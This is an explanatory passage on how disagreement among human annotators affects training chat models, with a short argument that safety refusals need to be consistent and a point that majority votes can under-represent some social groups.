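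Even so, a model can learn what most annotators want without their agreeing on every pair. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on making chat models more engaging, describes a test in which three annotators reviewed each pair. Models trained on conflicting labels, or on one annotator's label chosen at random, still did well on a stricter test set with multiple reviews. Tasks that require factual precision may need stricter agreement, according to the paper.

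Varied answers can defeat the purpose of a safety refusal. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 10% of its answers to a request, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting them. A developer therefore has good reason to want the model to make the same decision every time, even if some annotators would have allowed the request.

A developer who chooses one rule still has to decide whose rule it should be. Annotators also disagree about which requests are harmful, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. The developer can keep the individual votes to see who would choose a different rule, and still train the model to apply one rule consistently.
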